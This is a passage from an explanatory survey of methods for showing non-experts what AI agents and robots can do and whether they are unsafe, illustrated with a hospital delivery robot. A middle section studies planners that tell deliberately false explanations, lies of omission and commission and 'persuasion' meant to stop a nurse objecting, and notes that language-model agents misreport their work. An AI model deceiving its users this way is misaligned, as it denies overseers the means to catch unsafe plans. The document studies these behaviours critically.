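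Saisubramanian and colleagues also classify side effects by properties such as how severe they are, how often they occur and whether the agent can avoid them. The robot blocks the fire door on every trip through the passage, and could avoid this if there were an alcove nearby. The effect is reversible on an ordinary day, since the robot drives off after a couple of minutes, but during a fire it could cost lives. Blocking the door doesn't stop the robot from delivering the medicine. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such side effects are typically hard to identify at design time, because the agent still completes its task.

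The robot's camera may record the door on every trip, but the software can't determine from images alone that blocking the door is undesirable.

### Getting the missing facts from people

One remedy is to let people report side effects and have the planner learn to avoid them. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' approach, the planner puts the original task first but may accept a slightly worse plan to reduce side effects. If the hospital allowed an extra minute per trip, the robot could wait in an alcove and arrive after 8 minutes instead of 7. But if the only alternative took 11 minutes, the robot would keep blocking the door. The researchers therefore say the approach is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. For those, the engineers need to redesign the model and test it again.

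Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, study how a robot could collect such reports without asking too many questions. Their program chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of the question. It might ask a person to approve an action, choose the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one or step in to correct the robot. From the answers, it learns a penalty for each action, which it adds to the cost of the task:

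```
total cost = cost of the task + learned penalty for side effects
```

In the tests, the penalty was 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. When people corrected the robot, it learned to avoid side effects with relatively few questions, but somebody had to supervise it constantly. Avoiding harm also made trips longer. In a simulated city where driving over grass damaged it, the average cost of a trip rose from about 36 to 49.

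These results come from four simulated settings, with no user study. The program assumed that feedback was immediate and accurate, but a nurse may be busy or may not see the door behind the robot. The simulated robots could already detect the features that mattered, such as grass and puddles. If the hospital robot has no way to represent a fire door, it can't learn the right lesson from a nurse's complaint. It might learn to avoid this lift, or all lifts, and then block a fire door somewhere else.

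Several other methods surveyed by Saisubramanian and colleagues have the same weakness. In one, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the robot first looks for a plan that changes no feature people might care about. If there isn't one, it asks a person which features it may change. Another group of methods penalises the robot for disturbing its surroundings. A third infers what people want from how they have arranged a place, such as leaving the floor in front of a fire door empty. All of these could stop the robot from blocking the door, but only if its software represents whether the door is clear.

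People can also change the building instead of the robot, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. If someone puts a barrier in front of the fire door, the robot will have to wait elsewhere, even though its model still doesn't include the door. People would need to be able to push the barrier aside in an emergency. Environment shaping suits ward staff because they don't need to know anything about planning. But people can't rearrange every environment, and an updated robot may start waiting in a new place.

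None of this helps until someone notices the problem. Tests in a simulator may not reveal it, because the simulator's designers can leave out the same things. A better way to validate the model is to compare it with the building, for instance by having a fire officer follow the robot on a few trips. Saisubramanian and colleagues have set up a public collection of side effects reported from real systems. A hospital could use these reports as a checklist before it buys a robot.

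### Explanations that are deliberately false

In model reconciliation, every correction has to agree with the planner's model. If a designer drops this requirement, the same search can select false statements that make a plan look good. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed this out in 2017, and *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating.

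In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate the idea with a robot that has to photograph a swimming pool. Its user asks why it is taking a long detour, since the user's map shows a door leading straight towards the pool. A truthful explanation has to correct the map twice, because rubble blocks the way in two places, while a false explanation needs only one change. The robot could deny that the door exists, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the robot's model. Or it could invent rubble in front of the door, which is a lie of commission. After either lie, the robot's route is the best one on the user's map, so the user has no reason to object.

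Lies can be shorter than truthful explanations, but a program has to search through many more possible lies. A truthful explanation is a selection from the differences between the two models, so three differences allow only 2³, or 8, possible explanations. To find lies of commission, the program also has to consider changes to everything the models agree on. With 20 statements in each model, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's formula gives about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, possibilities.

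They also describe a more worrying version, which they call persuasion, where the plan doesn't have to be optimal even in the planner's own model. The program needs only a plan and an estimate of the user's beliefs, and it looks for changes to those beliefs that would make the plan seem best. Suppose the nurse knows about the fire door and asks why the robot doesn't wait in the alcove. The program could answer "There is a bed in the alcove", and the nurse would drop the objection whether or not there is a bed. A false answer would therefore stop the nurse from catching the unsafe plan.

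Chakraborti and Kambhampati emphasise that a planner produces such lies only if somebody programs it to. Language-model agents, however, can give inaccurate accounts of their work without being programmed to. Even truthful minimal explanations leave some false beliefs uncorrected. After learning that the corridor is closed, the nurse may still think that the passage takes 5 minutes, and so send for urgent medicine too late.

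### Would people accept a lie from a robot?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people recruited online to imagine a search-and-rescue team. Of these, 49 judged how a human should treat a human teammate, 50 judged how a robot should treat a human, and 48 judged how a human should treat a robot. In one scenario, a team member had taken a roundabout route. A full explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, and it would be quicker to say, falsely, that a single door was blocked.

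Approval was highest, at about 60%, when the lie was told to a robot. When participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, the positive response disappeared in the two groups where the victim was a human, but not where it was a robot. Across all the scenarios, which included other ways of misleading a teammate, people judged a robot that deceived a human much as they judged a human who did the same. Opinions were divided in every group, with many people clearly for or against.

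The researchers also asked about explaining the route by saying that two parts of the building were not connected on the upper part of the map, which was true but was not the real reason. More than half of the first group approved of this explanation and 15% objected. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave it. People may therefore be quite willing to accept a true explanation that is not faithful.

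The survey is weak evidence that people would accept lies from a hospital robot. Participants read that the lie helped the team or explained the plan more effectively, so they didn't have to consider whether the robot might be wrong. But a robot that lies to save a nurse time can't account for dangers missing from its model.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare deception by machines with medicine, where doctors once commonly deceived patients for the patients' own good. Support for this practice has fallen, partly because it damages trust. In their later paper, they conclude that deception is hard to justify when people and machines deal with each other repeatedly. Designers should either leave deception out or get people's consent in advance.

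A hospital could also check for deliberate lies. A separate program could compare every statement in an explanation with the planning model and reject any that don't match. It would catch an invented bed in the alcove if the model listed the alcove as free. But if the model still listed the corridor as closed an hour after the cleaners had left, the program would approve the statement that it was closed.

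## How can a user find out what an unfamiliar agent can do?

Before sending the hospital robot anywhere, a nurse who is new to Ward B may want to know what it can do, for instance whether it can open a closed door or deliver on a low battery. Comparing two plans for one trip doesn't answer such questions. The hospital may also have no access to the robot's planning model, since the manufacturer may keep its software secret.

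Asking the robot what it can do may not tell the nurse enough. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) points out that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often don't know which questions would reveal its safe limits. Tools that let people question a learned policy still rely on the user to think of the right questions. Verma and colleagues instead developed a program that tests the agent and produces a capability description, which states in the user's words when the agent can bring about a result and what else changes. The program treats the agent as a black box, so it needs no access to the agent's internal workings.

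### Replacing questions with tests

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019), addresses a simpler problem. It imagines a customer who wants a robot to deliver groceries. The customer could ask a human courier whether refrigerated food can go in an ordinary bag, and a "yes" in summer would give the customer reason to doubt the courier. A robot may be unable to answer because its software may not describe what its actions require or change. The researchers' program therefore gives the robot a sequence of actions to carry out in a simulator, and records how many the robot completes and the situation afterwards.

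The program must choose its tests carefully because there are so many possible descriptions. Before an action, a fact may have to be true, have to be false or not matter. The action may then make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, the researchers exclude two as redundant, such as requiring a fact to be true and then making it true. With two actions and five facts, the remaining seven combinations allow 7^(2×5), or about 280 million, descriptions. The program looks for a test on which two rival descriptions predict different results. It starts with partial descriptions that cover only a few facts, so a single result can rule out millions of full descriptions.

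### From keystrokes to capabilities

This first program described the agent's basic actions, which are often too small to mean much to a user. Verma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent controls Link by pressing keyboard keys. W moves him up one cell if he is already facing up and the way is free, but only turns him if he is facing another way. E picks up the key or defeats the monster, whichever is in front of him.

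Even an accurate list of keystrokes may not show whether the agent can defeat the monster, because that depends on how well its software plans. Verma and colleagues use "capability" to mean a result the agent can bring about with its current planning software. A software update can therefore change an agent's capabilities even if its keys stay the same.

Their program needs the agent, a simulator and a list of the user's concepts, such as "alive" and "next to". Each concept comes with a rule for working out from the simulator's data whether it applies. The program then works in four steps:

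1. It gives the agent random tasks and records every situation the agent passes through.
2. It translates these situations into the user's concepts and removes repeats. Many keystrokes disappear at this point, because they change nothing that the concepts cover.
3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability, replaces particular names with general terms such as "monster", and merges candidates that have the same form.
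4. It tests which conditions each candidate requires and which facts it changes.

One of the capabilities it finds in the game looks like this:

```
capability: defeat the monster
  before: the monster is alive and in cell 2
          the player is in cell 1, next to the monster
  after:  the monster is defeated and cell 2 is empty
          the player is no longer next to the monster
```

### Testing one condition

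In the fourth step, the program might compare two descriptions of this capability, one in which the monster must be alive beforehand and one in which it must not be. It puts Link next to a living monster and tells the agent to reach a situation where the monster is gone. The agent succeeds, so the program discards the second description.

It takes at least one more test to find out whether a condition is necessary or makes no difference. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the robot can deliver to Ward B only with a charged battery. The program can run the same delivery twice in a simulator and change nothing but the battery:

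| | Battery charged | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the battery must be charged | Delivers | Fails |
| Prediction if the battery must be low | Fails | Delivers |
| Prediction if the battery doesn't matter | Delivers | Delivers |
| What the robot does | Delivers | Fails |

The first run rules out the second description, and the second run rules out the third. The nurse can then read "The robot can deliver to Ward B if its battery is charged" without having thought to ask about it.

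The program translates the start and the target from the nurse's words into the simulator's data, so the robot doesn't have to process those words. The robot then uses its usual software to try to get from the start to the target.

### Tests with games and with people

Verma and colleagues tested the program on four simple video games. Some of the agents searched for a solution to each task, while others followed a hand-written policy. The program needed more tests as the games got larger. It also usually needed more for the agents with a hand-written policy, because many tasks required them to pass through situations that their policy would not lead to. But each test was quicker with these agents because they didn't have to search.

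For the user study, the researchers recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 84. Everyone learned the rules of the Zelda-like game. Then 41 people read descriptions of the keystrokes, and 43 read descriptions of six capabilities. In each of five questions, they saw two pictures of the game and had to choose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that led from the first to the second.

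People with the capability descriptions answered all five questions faster, and each difference was statistically significant. They also gave more correct answers, although the reported tests covered only the times. Most people understood the descriptions. Everyone chose the right short label for four of the six capabilities. For the other two, 91% chose correctly for "go next to the door" and 84% for "pick up the key". The other 16% mistook picking up the key for breaking it.

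The keystrokes were easy to improve on. One answer could be more than ten key presses long, so almost any description in larger steps would probably have saved people time. Every description was also of a working agent, and the questions were about how to reach a given situation. The study is good evidence that laypeople can read and use capability descriptions, but it didn't test whether they would notice from a description that an agent is unsafe.

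The method also depends on assumptions that are easier to meet in a game than in a hospital. The same attempt in the same situation must always have the same result, but the robot's lift may be full one day and empty the next. All the relevant facts must be observable, but a real robot can't see round corners. Someone must also supply the simulator and define the concepts.

### Random outcomes

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, drop the first of these assumptions. Their program finds out which outcomes are possible, then estimates how likely each one is from how often it occurred in the tests. In one example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge and it is at the item's location. It succeeds in 70% of attempts, runs out of charge instead in 20%, and changes nothing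 in the other 10%. A café owner would want to know that one attempt in five leaves the robot without charge, which the description "can pick up items" would omit.

The researchers tested the program on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and a lift controller, and its descriptions closely matched the agents' true behaviour. They could compare it with an older method on four of the agents. Their program needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of that method to match that version's best accuracy.

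Rare outcomes are still easy to miss. The program repeated each test five times. If a robot does something dangerous in one attempt out of 20, five attempts will miss it 77% of the time, and even 25 attempts will miss it 28% of the time. Some tests would also be too dangerous to run for real, such as starting a fire in a hospital to find out where its robot stops. Verma and colleagues do not settle when it is safe to test a real agent without a simulator.

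### Agents that change after deployment

A capability description can go out of date when the manufacturer updates the software or a part wears out. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will struggle to collect enough samples.

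An observer can easily miss that the rover has lost an ability, because it just does something else when it can no longer collect samples at half charge. Nayyar and colleagues infer such losses indirectly. If the old description allows a shorter plan than the one the agent now uses, the agent has probably lost an ability that the shorter plan needs. This works only if the agent always chooses the shortest plan it can. Their program then tests just the parts of the description that may have changed.

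In a simulated rover problem where half of the description was out of date, this took an average of 61 tests, while the 2019 method needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. But the shortcut can miss changes that don't show up in the observed behaviour. When more than half of the description had changed, its accuracy was at least 70% in only five of the six test problems. The 2019 method always produced a fully accurate description, so a hospital that relies on the description for safety has good reason to repeat the full set of tests after an update.

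### Language-model agents

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents. The program keeps two descriptions of each capability. The pessimistic one covers only situations in which the agent has acted during testing, while the optimistic one also covers every situation that the results so far don't rule out. The program chooses tests for which the two descriptions give different predictions, and at the end it returns the pessimistic one. This is sensible for safety because that description doesn't cover untested situations.

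One agent used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a small grid with locked doors, a key and pools of lava. Another used Llama-3.1-8B to choose actions for a simulated robot arm that handled blocks. The program found limits that a user would have had trouble guessing:

| Task | What the program found |
|---|---|
| Go to the north-west of the grid | Succeeds 10% of the time; also picks up a key and opens a door that it doesn't need |
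| Fetch the blue key in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails if it starts near the key |
| Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

The robot arm often failed because its vision software mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. Both language models are small and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The odd pattern of failures is more informative. Most people would assume that an agent that can fetch a key from across the grid can also fetch it from nearby, and a description based on tests corrects that assumption.

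Bramblett and colleagues report no study with users. In their evaluation, they removed the conditions under which the agent never achieved its aim, which made it easier to measure how well the program describes what an agent can do. A safety reviewer would want those failures included, since an agent that fails to stack a block may still knock over the tower.

### How far a finite set of tests can go

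No one can test an agent in every situation. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study mathematically when a limited number of tests can support a general claim. An average is relatively easy to estimate. For example, a hospital can estimate how often the robot arrives on time from a random sample of deliveries, as long as later deliveries resemble the sample. If the hospital wants a separate figure for each of several wards that have little in common, the number of tests it needs grows in proportion to the number of wards.

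A claim that something never happens is much harder to support, because an agent's errors may all lie in a few situations that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, black-box tests can't reliably tell a perfect system from one with a few errors unless they cover a large share of the possible cases. Suppose the hospital robot can meet a million different situations and blocks the fire door in only ten of them. Even 100,000 different tests chosen at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

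This is consistent with the guarantees for capability discovery, which needs far fewer tests because the 2021 method assumes that a simple list of conditions in the user's words determines whether a capability works. If that is true, the program can test the conditions separately instead of trying every combination. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that certifying such a claim requires some known structure that links the agent to its tasks.

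This assumption can fail for language-model agents. When Bramblett and colleagues generalised their descriptions from particular places to places of the same kind, the predictions became poor. The agent in the grid could pick up the key from some areas but not from others with the same connections. In a hospital, successful tests on Ward B may therefore be weak evidence about Ward C, even if the two wards have the same layout.

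### Hazards that the vocabulary leaves out

A capability description can use only the concepts somebody supplied. If "fire door" isn't one of them, the description of a trip through the service passage will list the robot's new position and the delivered medicine but not the blocked door. More tests won't help, because the program translates every result into the same vocabulary. For the version with random outcomes, Verma and colleagues prove that a description with some concepts missing still lists only changes that can happen. The description is complete only if the vocabulary contains every concept needed to describe the agent's behaviour.

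Some gaps in the vocabulary are harmless. The vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has no word for the direction Link is facing, although he must face the monster to defeat it. The user doesn't need to know his direction because the agent can turn him round. The fire door is different because the robot does nothing to correct the problem and people may need the door while it is blocked.

The nurse or a fire officer can fill the gap by adding "fire door is clear" to the list of concepts. The robot's planning model doesn't have to contain this fact, because the program examines the robot's behaviour from outside. This is a major advantage over explanations that come from the model itself. But the simulator must include the door, and someone must define "clear" correctly. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that definitions can be inaccurate. In one of their examples, a block is "on" another if it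 is higher and has the same horizontal position, so a block hanging in the air would count as "on" the block below it. If a hospital defined "clear" as half a metre of free space, it might overlook a robot that leaves too little room for a bed.

A program that compares only the start and end of a delivery can leave a concept out of its description, even if the concept is correct. The robot blocks the door for two minutes and then drives away, so the door is clear before and after the trip. The program that Bramblett and colleagues developed works out a capability's effects by comparing the start and end, so its description of the delivery could omit the blocked door. But it also searches the changes in between for new capabilities, as the 2021 method does, and could list blocking the door as a separate one. The nurse would then know that the robot can block the door, but not that it does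 so on deliveries. The hospital could get this into the description of the delivery by adding the concept "the robot has blocked a fire door on this trip", which stays true until the end.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A description of an agent's capabilities tells the user what it can achieve when given a particular goal, which may differ from its tendency, or what it usually does when it has a choice. If the robot can wait in an alcove near the lift, a description might correctly state that it can reach Ward B without blocking the fire door. The robot may still wait in front of the door on every trip because that is a minute faster.

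For a safety property, the most useful finding is that the agent can't do something. If the robot can't enter the operating theatre, its preferences about routes don't matter there. If it can block a fire door, the hospital also has to find out how often and under what conditions it does so. Any robot can put refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, so the customer in the grocery example likewise needs to know whether this one would.

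It can be difficult to tell an agent's preferences from its real limits by behaviour alone. One agent that Bramblett and colleagues tested always put block A on block C if C was free, and otherwise put it on B. This preference came from how its software chose between equally good options. A user who saw only the first case might conclude that the agent couldn't use B. Bramblett and colleagues describe separating the two as an open problem.

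Users can also make the opposite error and mistake inability for good behaviour. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warns that an agent that fails at a task may look safe because it never gets far enough to leak information. The institute recommends measuring capability and safety separately and examining everything an agent does along the way, since it can take a bad step and still reach a good final result. For example, a hospital robot that often breaks down before it reaches the lift will seldom block the fire door, but repairing it could make it more dangerous.

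To learn what the robot tends to do, the hospital would have to order an ordinary delivery without mentioning the alcove and record where the robot waits. It would also have to vary the circumstances, because a robot that uses the alcove when it has 10 minutes may wait in front of the fire door when it has only 7.

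## Can examples of behaviour reveal an unsafe policy?

Recordings of ordinary deliveries would show where the hospital robot tends to wait, but someone has to watch them. If the robot ran on a learned policy that covered a million situations, watching five seconds of each would take 58 days without a break. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a kind of policy summary in which a program picks a fixed number of short clips instead. Whether the summary is useful for checking safety depends on how the program picks them.

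*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn by trial and reward. It lists four ways to explain a whole policy: providing summaries, making the policy itself readable, making the description of its environment readable, and building visual tools for analysis. Summaries made of clips suit non-experts because anyone can watch them.

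### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, has become a standard method for comparison. It works with agents that estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then follow their policy. The program runs the agent many times and gives each situation an importance score, which *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes as follows:

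```
importance of a situation = value of the best action − value of the worst action
```

The summary consists of clips around the situations with the highest scores. Here are two situations from a trip to Ward B, with invented values:

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Score | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction near the pharmacy | Turn towards the passage: 8 | Turn towards the loading bay: 2 | 6 | Yes |
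| Waiting for the lift | Wait in front of the fire door: 5.0 | Wait in the alcove: 4.9 | 0.1 | No |

The robot's reward depends only on delivery time, so the two waiting places have almost the same value. A nurse who watches the summary will see the robot turn sensibly at junctions but will not see it block the fire door.

Engineers could train the robot with a large penalty for blocking fire doors. If waiting at the door then had a value of −50, the score would be 54.9 and HIGHLIGHTS would include the clip. But the robot would wait in the alcove instead, so the clip would show it behaving well. HIGHLIGHTS therefore tends to show dangers that the agent has already learned to avoid and to leave out those that its training never covered.

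A summary can still include a danger by luck. Each clip includes a few seconds before and after the chosen moment, so the fire door might appear if the lift were close to a junction. The score also depends on what else the robot could do. If it could drive back to the pharmacy, with a value of 1.0, the score for the wait would rise to 4.0, although the difference in value between the door and the alcove would be the same. *I Don't Think So* (2021) subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst, which would keep the score at 0.1.

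*I Don't Think So* mainly proposes comparing two agents by showing situations in which they would act differently. A hospital could use this after updating an agent's software to see how its behaviour had changed. However, if the old and new versions both blocked the same fire door, the comparison would not reveal the problem, because it shows only differences.

Even for ordinary behaviour, large differences in value between actions can be uninformative. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* found that the highest-scoring situations had Pac-Man right next to food. Eating the food is much better than moving away from it, but few viewers would need help to predict that Pac-Man will eat it.

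### Choosing clips for what the viewer will infer

Another approach is to choose examples from which a viewer can work out the rest of the policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares two assumptions about how viewers do this. A viewer may infer the agent's goal and predict what would serve it, or may expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar situations. Someone who had seen the hospital robot hurry everywhere could use the first method to predict that it would choose the fastest waiting place. A viewer using the second method would need to have seen it wait somewhere similar.

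In computer simulations, summaries usually worked best when the program that chose the examples and the simulated viewer used the same method. Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in situations the summary had left out. Some predicted moves on a grid, and others treatment decisions in a simulation of HIV. People seemed to use different methods in the two tasks, so a designer can't assume that one kind of summary will suit everyone.

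The study tested prediction, using agents that had no faults. A summary designed for prediction may also neglect rare dangers, because one of the programs picks examples that minimise the total wrong predictions across the remaining situations.

### Can people see where an agent is weak?

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether clips help people recognise an agent's limitations. They used the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road without getting hit by a car and then cross a river by jumping on logs. They trained three agents:

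- One played well and reached level 4.6 on average.
- One could see cars from too far away. It crossed the road so cautiously that it often ran out of time, and it reached level 2.0.
- One had received a penalty of 10,000 for drowning during training, instead of the usual 200. It never got past level 1, because it would not jump onto the logs.

The researchers made 11 kinds of summary, most of them with four clips of about five seconds. Some showed only moments the agent rated as favourable, and some showed only moments it rated as bad. Others showed common situations, rare ones, or a mixture. The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. The questions included where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and whether it could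 reach advanced levels.

No kind of summary gave people a correct picture of all three agents. Clips of only good moments or only bad moments were particularly misleading. People who saw the best player's worst or most uncertain moments underrated it. One score compared where people thought the overcautious player needed practice with where it actually lost lives, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. Clips of rare situations scored 0.75, while a mixture of common and rare situations scored 0.04. Summaries with one clip of every type worked badly, perhaps because so much variety confused people.

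People's confidence varied little between the kinds of summary. Feeling sure was therefore a poor guide to whether the clips had misled them.

The agent that avoided water is the most relevant to safety. In 2,000 test games it never drowned, but it lost all 6,000 of its lives to cars or the time limit. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. Sequeira and Gervasio think its behaviour was too monotonous for any of their methods to pick out revealing moments. The scoring may also have understated viewers' accuracy, because it treated the places where the agent lost lives as the right answer. A viewer who correctly said that this agent needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong.

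The best clue to this agent's fault was that it never stood on a log in any of the clips. People can easily overlook such an absence unless they have a reason to look for it.

### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

A counterfactual state is an altered picture of a situation, changed just enough for the agent to choose a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produced such pictures for video games in four steps:

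1. The program takes a moment from a game and an action that the agent did not choose.
2. It compresses the agent's internal representation of that moment into a short list of numbers.
3. It changes the numbers gradually until the agent would probably choose the other action.
4. A neural network draws a game screen to match, keeping the rest of the original picture as far as it can.

The user sees the original screen, the altered screen and a third picture that highlights the differences. In the game Space Invaders, for example, an agent that was moving left and shooting would have moved right if a certain enemy had not been there.

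To test whether these pictures help non-experts, the researchers used the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. They chose this fault because it was subtle. The agent scored almost as many points as a normal one, and people could not identify it just by watching. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which made its fault obvious.

Two groups of 30 people who were not experts in machine learning took part. They played the game for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they looked at ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. The program added up their ticks in a chart, and the participants answered the original questions again.

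| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures: chose the faulty agent | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Altered pictures: named the fault | 0% | 60% |
| Real pictures: chose the faulty agent | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The group in the last row saw real screens instead of altered ones. For each moment, the program searched 25 million recorded screens for the most similar one in which the agent took a different action. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but these pictures didn't help. The closest match was often very different from the original, for instance with many more enemies. Sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the fault.

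In the altered pictures, the faulty agent's ship never moved, because the ship's position did not affect what the agent did. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which describes a later method of making such pictures, reports the same pattern. Neither method moved the ship that the agent could not see, even when the agent had to do the exact opposite of its original action. For a normal agent, both methods sometimes moved the ship.

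This is unusually good evidence that an explanation can help non-experts find a fault that they can't see by watching the agent. However, the task gave participants a lot of help. They knew that one of the two agents was faulty, so guessing would have been right half the time. They also had a list of four objects to consider, and the chart drew their attention to the one that rarely mattered.

A nurse might look at twenty altered pictures of the hospital robot waiting for the lift, where some show a crowd or a bed in the way but the fire door is the same in all of them. The nurse could infer that the door has no influence on where the robot waits, but would have to think of the door without seeing it on a list.

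### Letting the user choose the clips

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let the user decide what to look for. Their program searches a library of recordings for clips that match a description. The user chooses how the clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For the hospital robot, a useful query would be:

```
start:    robot at the pharmacy, fire door clear
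between:  fire door stops being clear
end:      robot at Ward B

in logic: (at pharmacy and door clear)
          and F (not door clear)
          and F G (at Ward B)
```

The last three lines are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. F means "at some point" and G means "from then on", up to the end of the clip. The user sees only drop-down menus, and the program translates the choices into logic. It then reads through a recording to a point where a matching clip could end, and reads backwards from there to find where the clip starts. The search itself took about a fifth of a second in tests.

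This query would find a blocked fire door even if the robot's policy gave the door no importance, which is a major advantage over HIGHLIGHTS. However, the menus must include "fire door clear", and an expert decides what goes into them. ASQ-IT also relies on the user to think of the question, unlike programs that test an agent's capabilities automatically.

The researchers first let people write queries in their own words, but found requests such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" too ambiguous for a program. They settled on menus after several rounds of trials. For a simulated car on a motorway, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

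In the first of two studies, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries with clips or written descriptions. They answered six questions with four options each, and about 90% of them were right on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition about what happens in between. Ignoring that condition would matter in the hospital, where the robot blocks the door only in the middle of the trip.

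Many participants also said they would have liked to see how the car would react to obstacles, emergency vehicles or another car braking suddenly. These are sensible safety questions, but the menus did not cover them.

The second study tested fault-finding, with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. The simulated car drove normally until a certain event, such as being in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then switched to a different policy. In one version, the new policy tried to hit other cars. The students had to find the event that triggered the switch. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. Amitai and colleagues report that the students with ASQ-IT did better. This is weak evidence about how nurses would do, because the study had so few participants and all of them were technically trained.

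How the students worked is more informative than the comparison. One student suspected that being above another car triggered the fault, perhaps only in the second lane. The student planned to search for clips of that situation, first in the second lane to reproduce the fault, then in other lanes to see whether the idea was wrong. A fixed set of clips makes this kind of test much harder.

Clips that match a query show what has already happened. When the same student asked for a difficult manoeuvre, hoping to see the car fail, the researcher had to explain that the program could show only successful matches. If a nurse asks for clips of a blocked fire door and gets none, the robot may still block the door in a situation nobody has recorded.

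### Rules, text and charts

A summary can also describe behaviour in general terms, so that the viewer doesn't have to find the pattern. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) extracted short rules from the behaviour of an agent that had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. One rule was that the agent turns if there is lava ahead. The agent followed this rule 99% of the time and moved forward into the lava the other 1%.

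The rule describes the agent well but is a poor safety guarantee. A hospital robot that kept fire doors clear on 99% of trips and made 50 trips a day would block a door every other day on average. McCarthy and colleagues suggest turning such rules into constraints the agent must obey, which would be safer than treating them as facts about what it always does.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write summaries of agents' behaviour. A program translated 50 recorded runs into sentences and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models. One summary described an agent looking for a door as following the wall on its right, a strategy that a viewer might not work out from a few clips. Six researchers in the field also watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81% of the researchers' points, and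 the researchers accepted about 82% of the model's points, counting partial agreement as half. None of the researchers agreed with the model's statement that one agent frequently checked for walls.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text summary was better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. Participants then matched a summary with one of three short videos. Those who had read text did not do clearly better or worse than those who had watched clips, but they were clearly more confident for one of the three agents. Participants did not have to judge whether an agent was faulty or unsafe, although one of the agents acted entirely at random.

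Summaries become harder to read when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's work as a chart of who completed each task and in what order. In a study with 20 people, participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with this chart, and 3.1 with a separate flow chart for each agent. In another study, 21 people predicted a team's behaviour better when the explanation separated what must happen before a task from what may need to happen.

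The questions in both studies were about how the team worked, and neither study included a fault. The summaries showed only the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different charts, so a summary of three would leave out 97, and a dangerous plan could easily be among them.

### Which studies asked people to find a fault?

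| Study | Participants | Task | Fault to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Gervasio | 77 people online | Judge where three players were weak | Yes |
| Olson and colleagues | 60 non-experts | Choose the faulty agent and name its fault | Yes |
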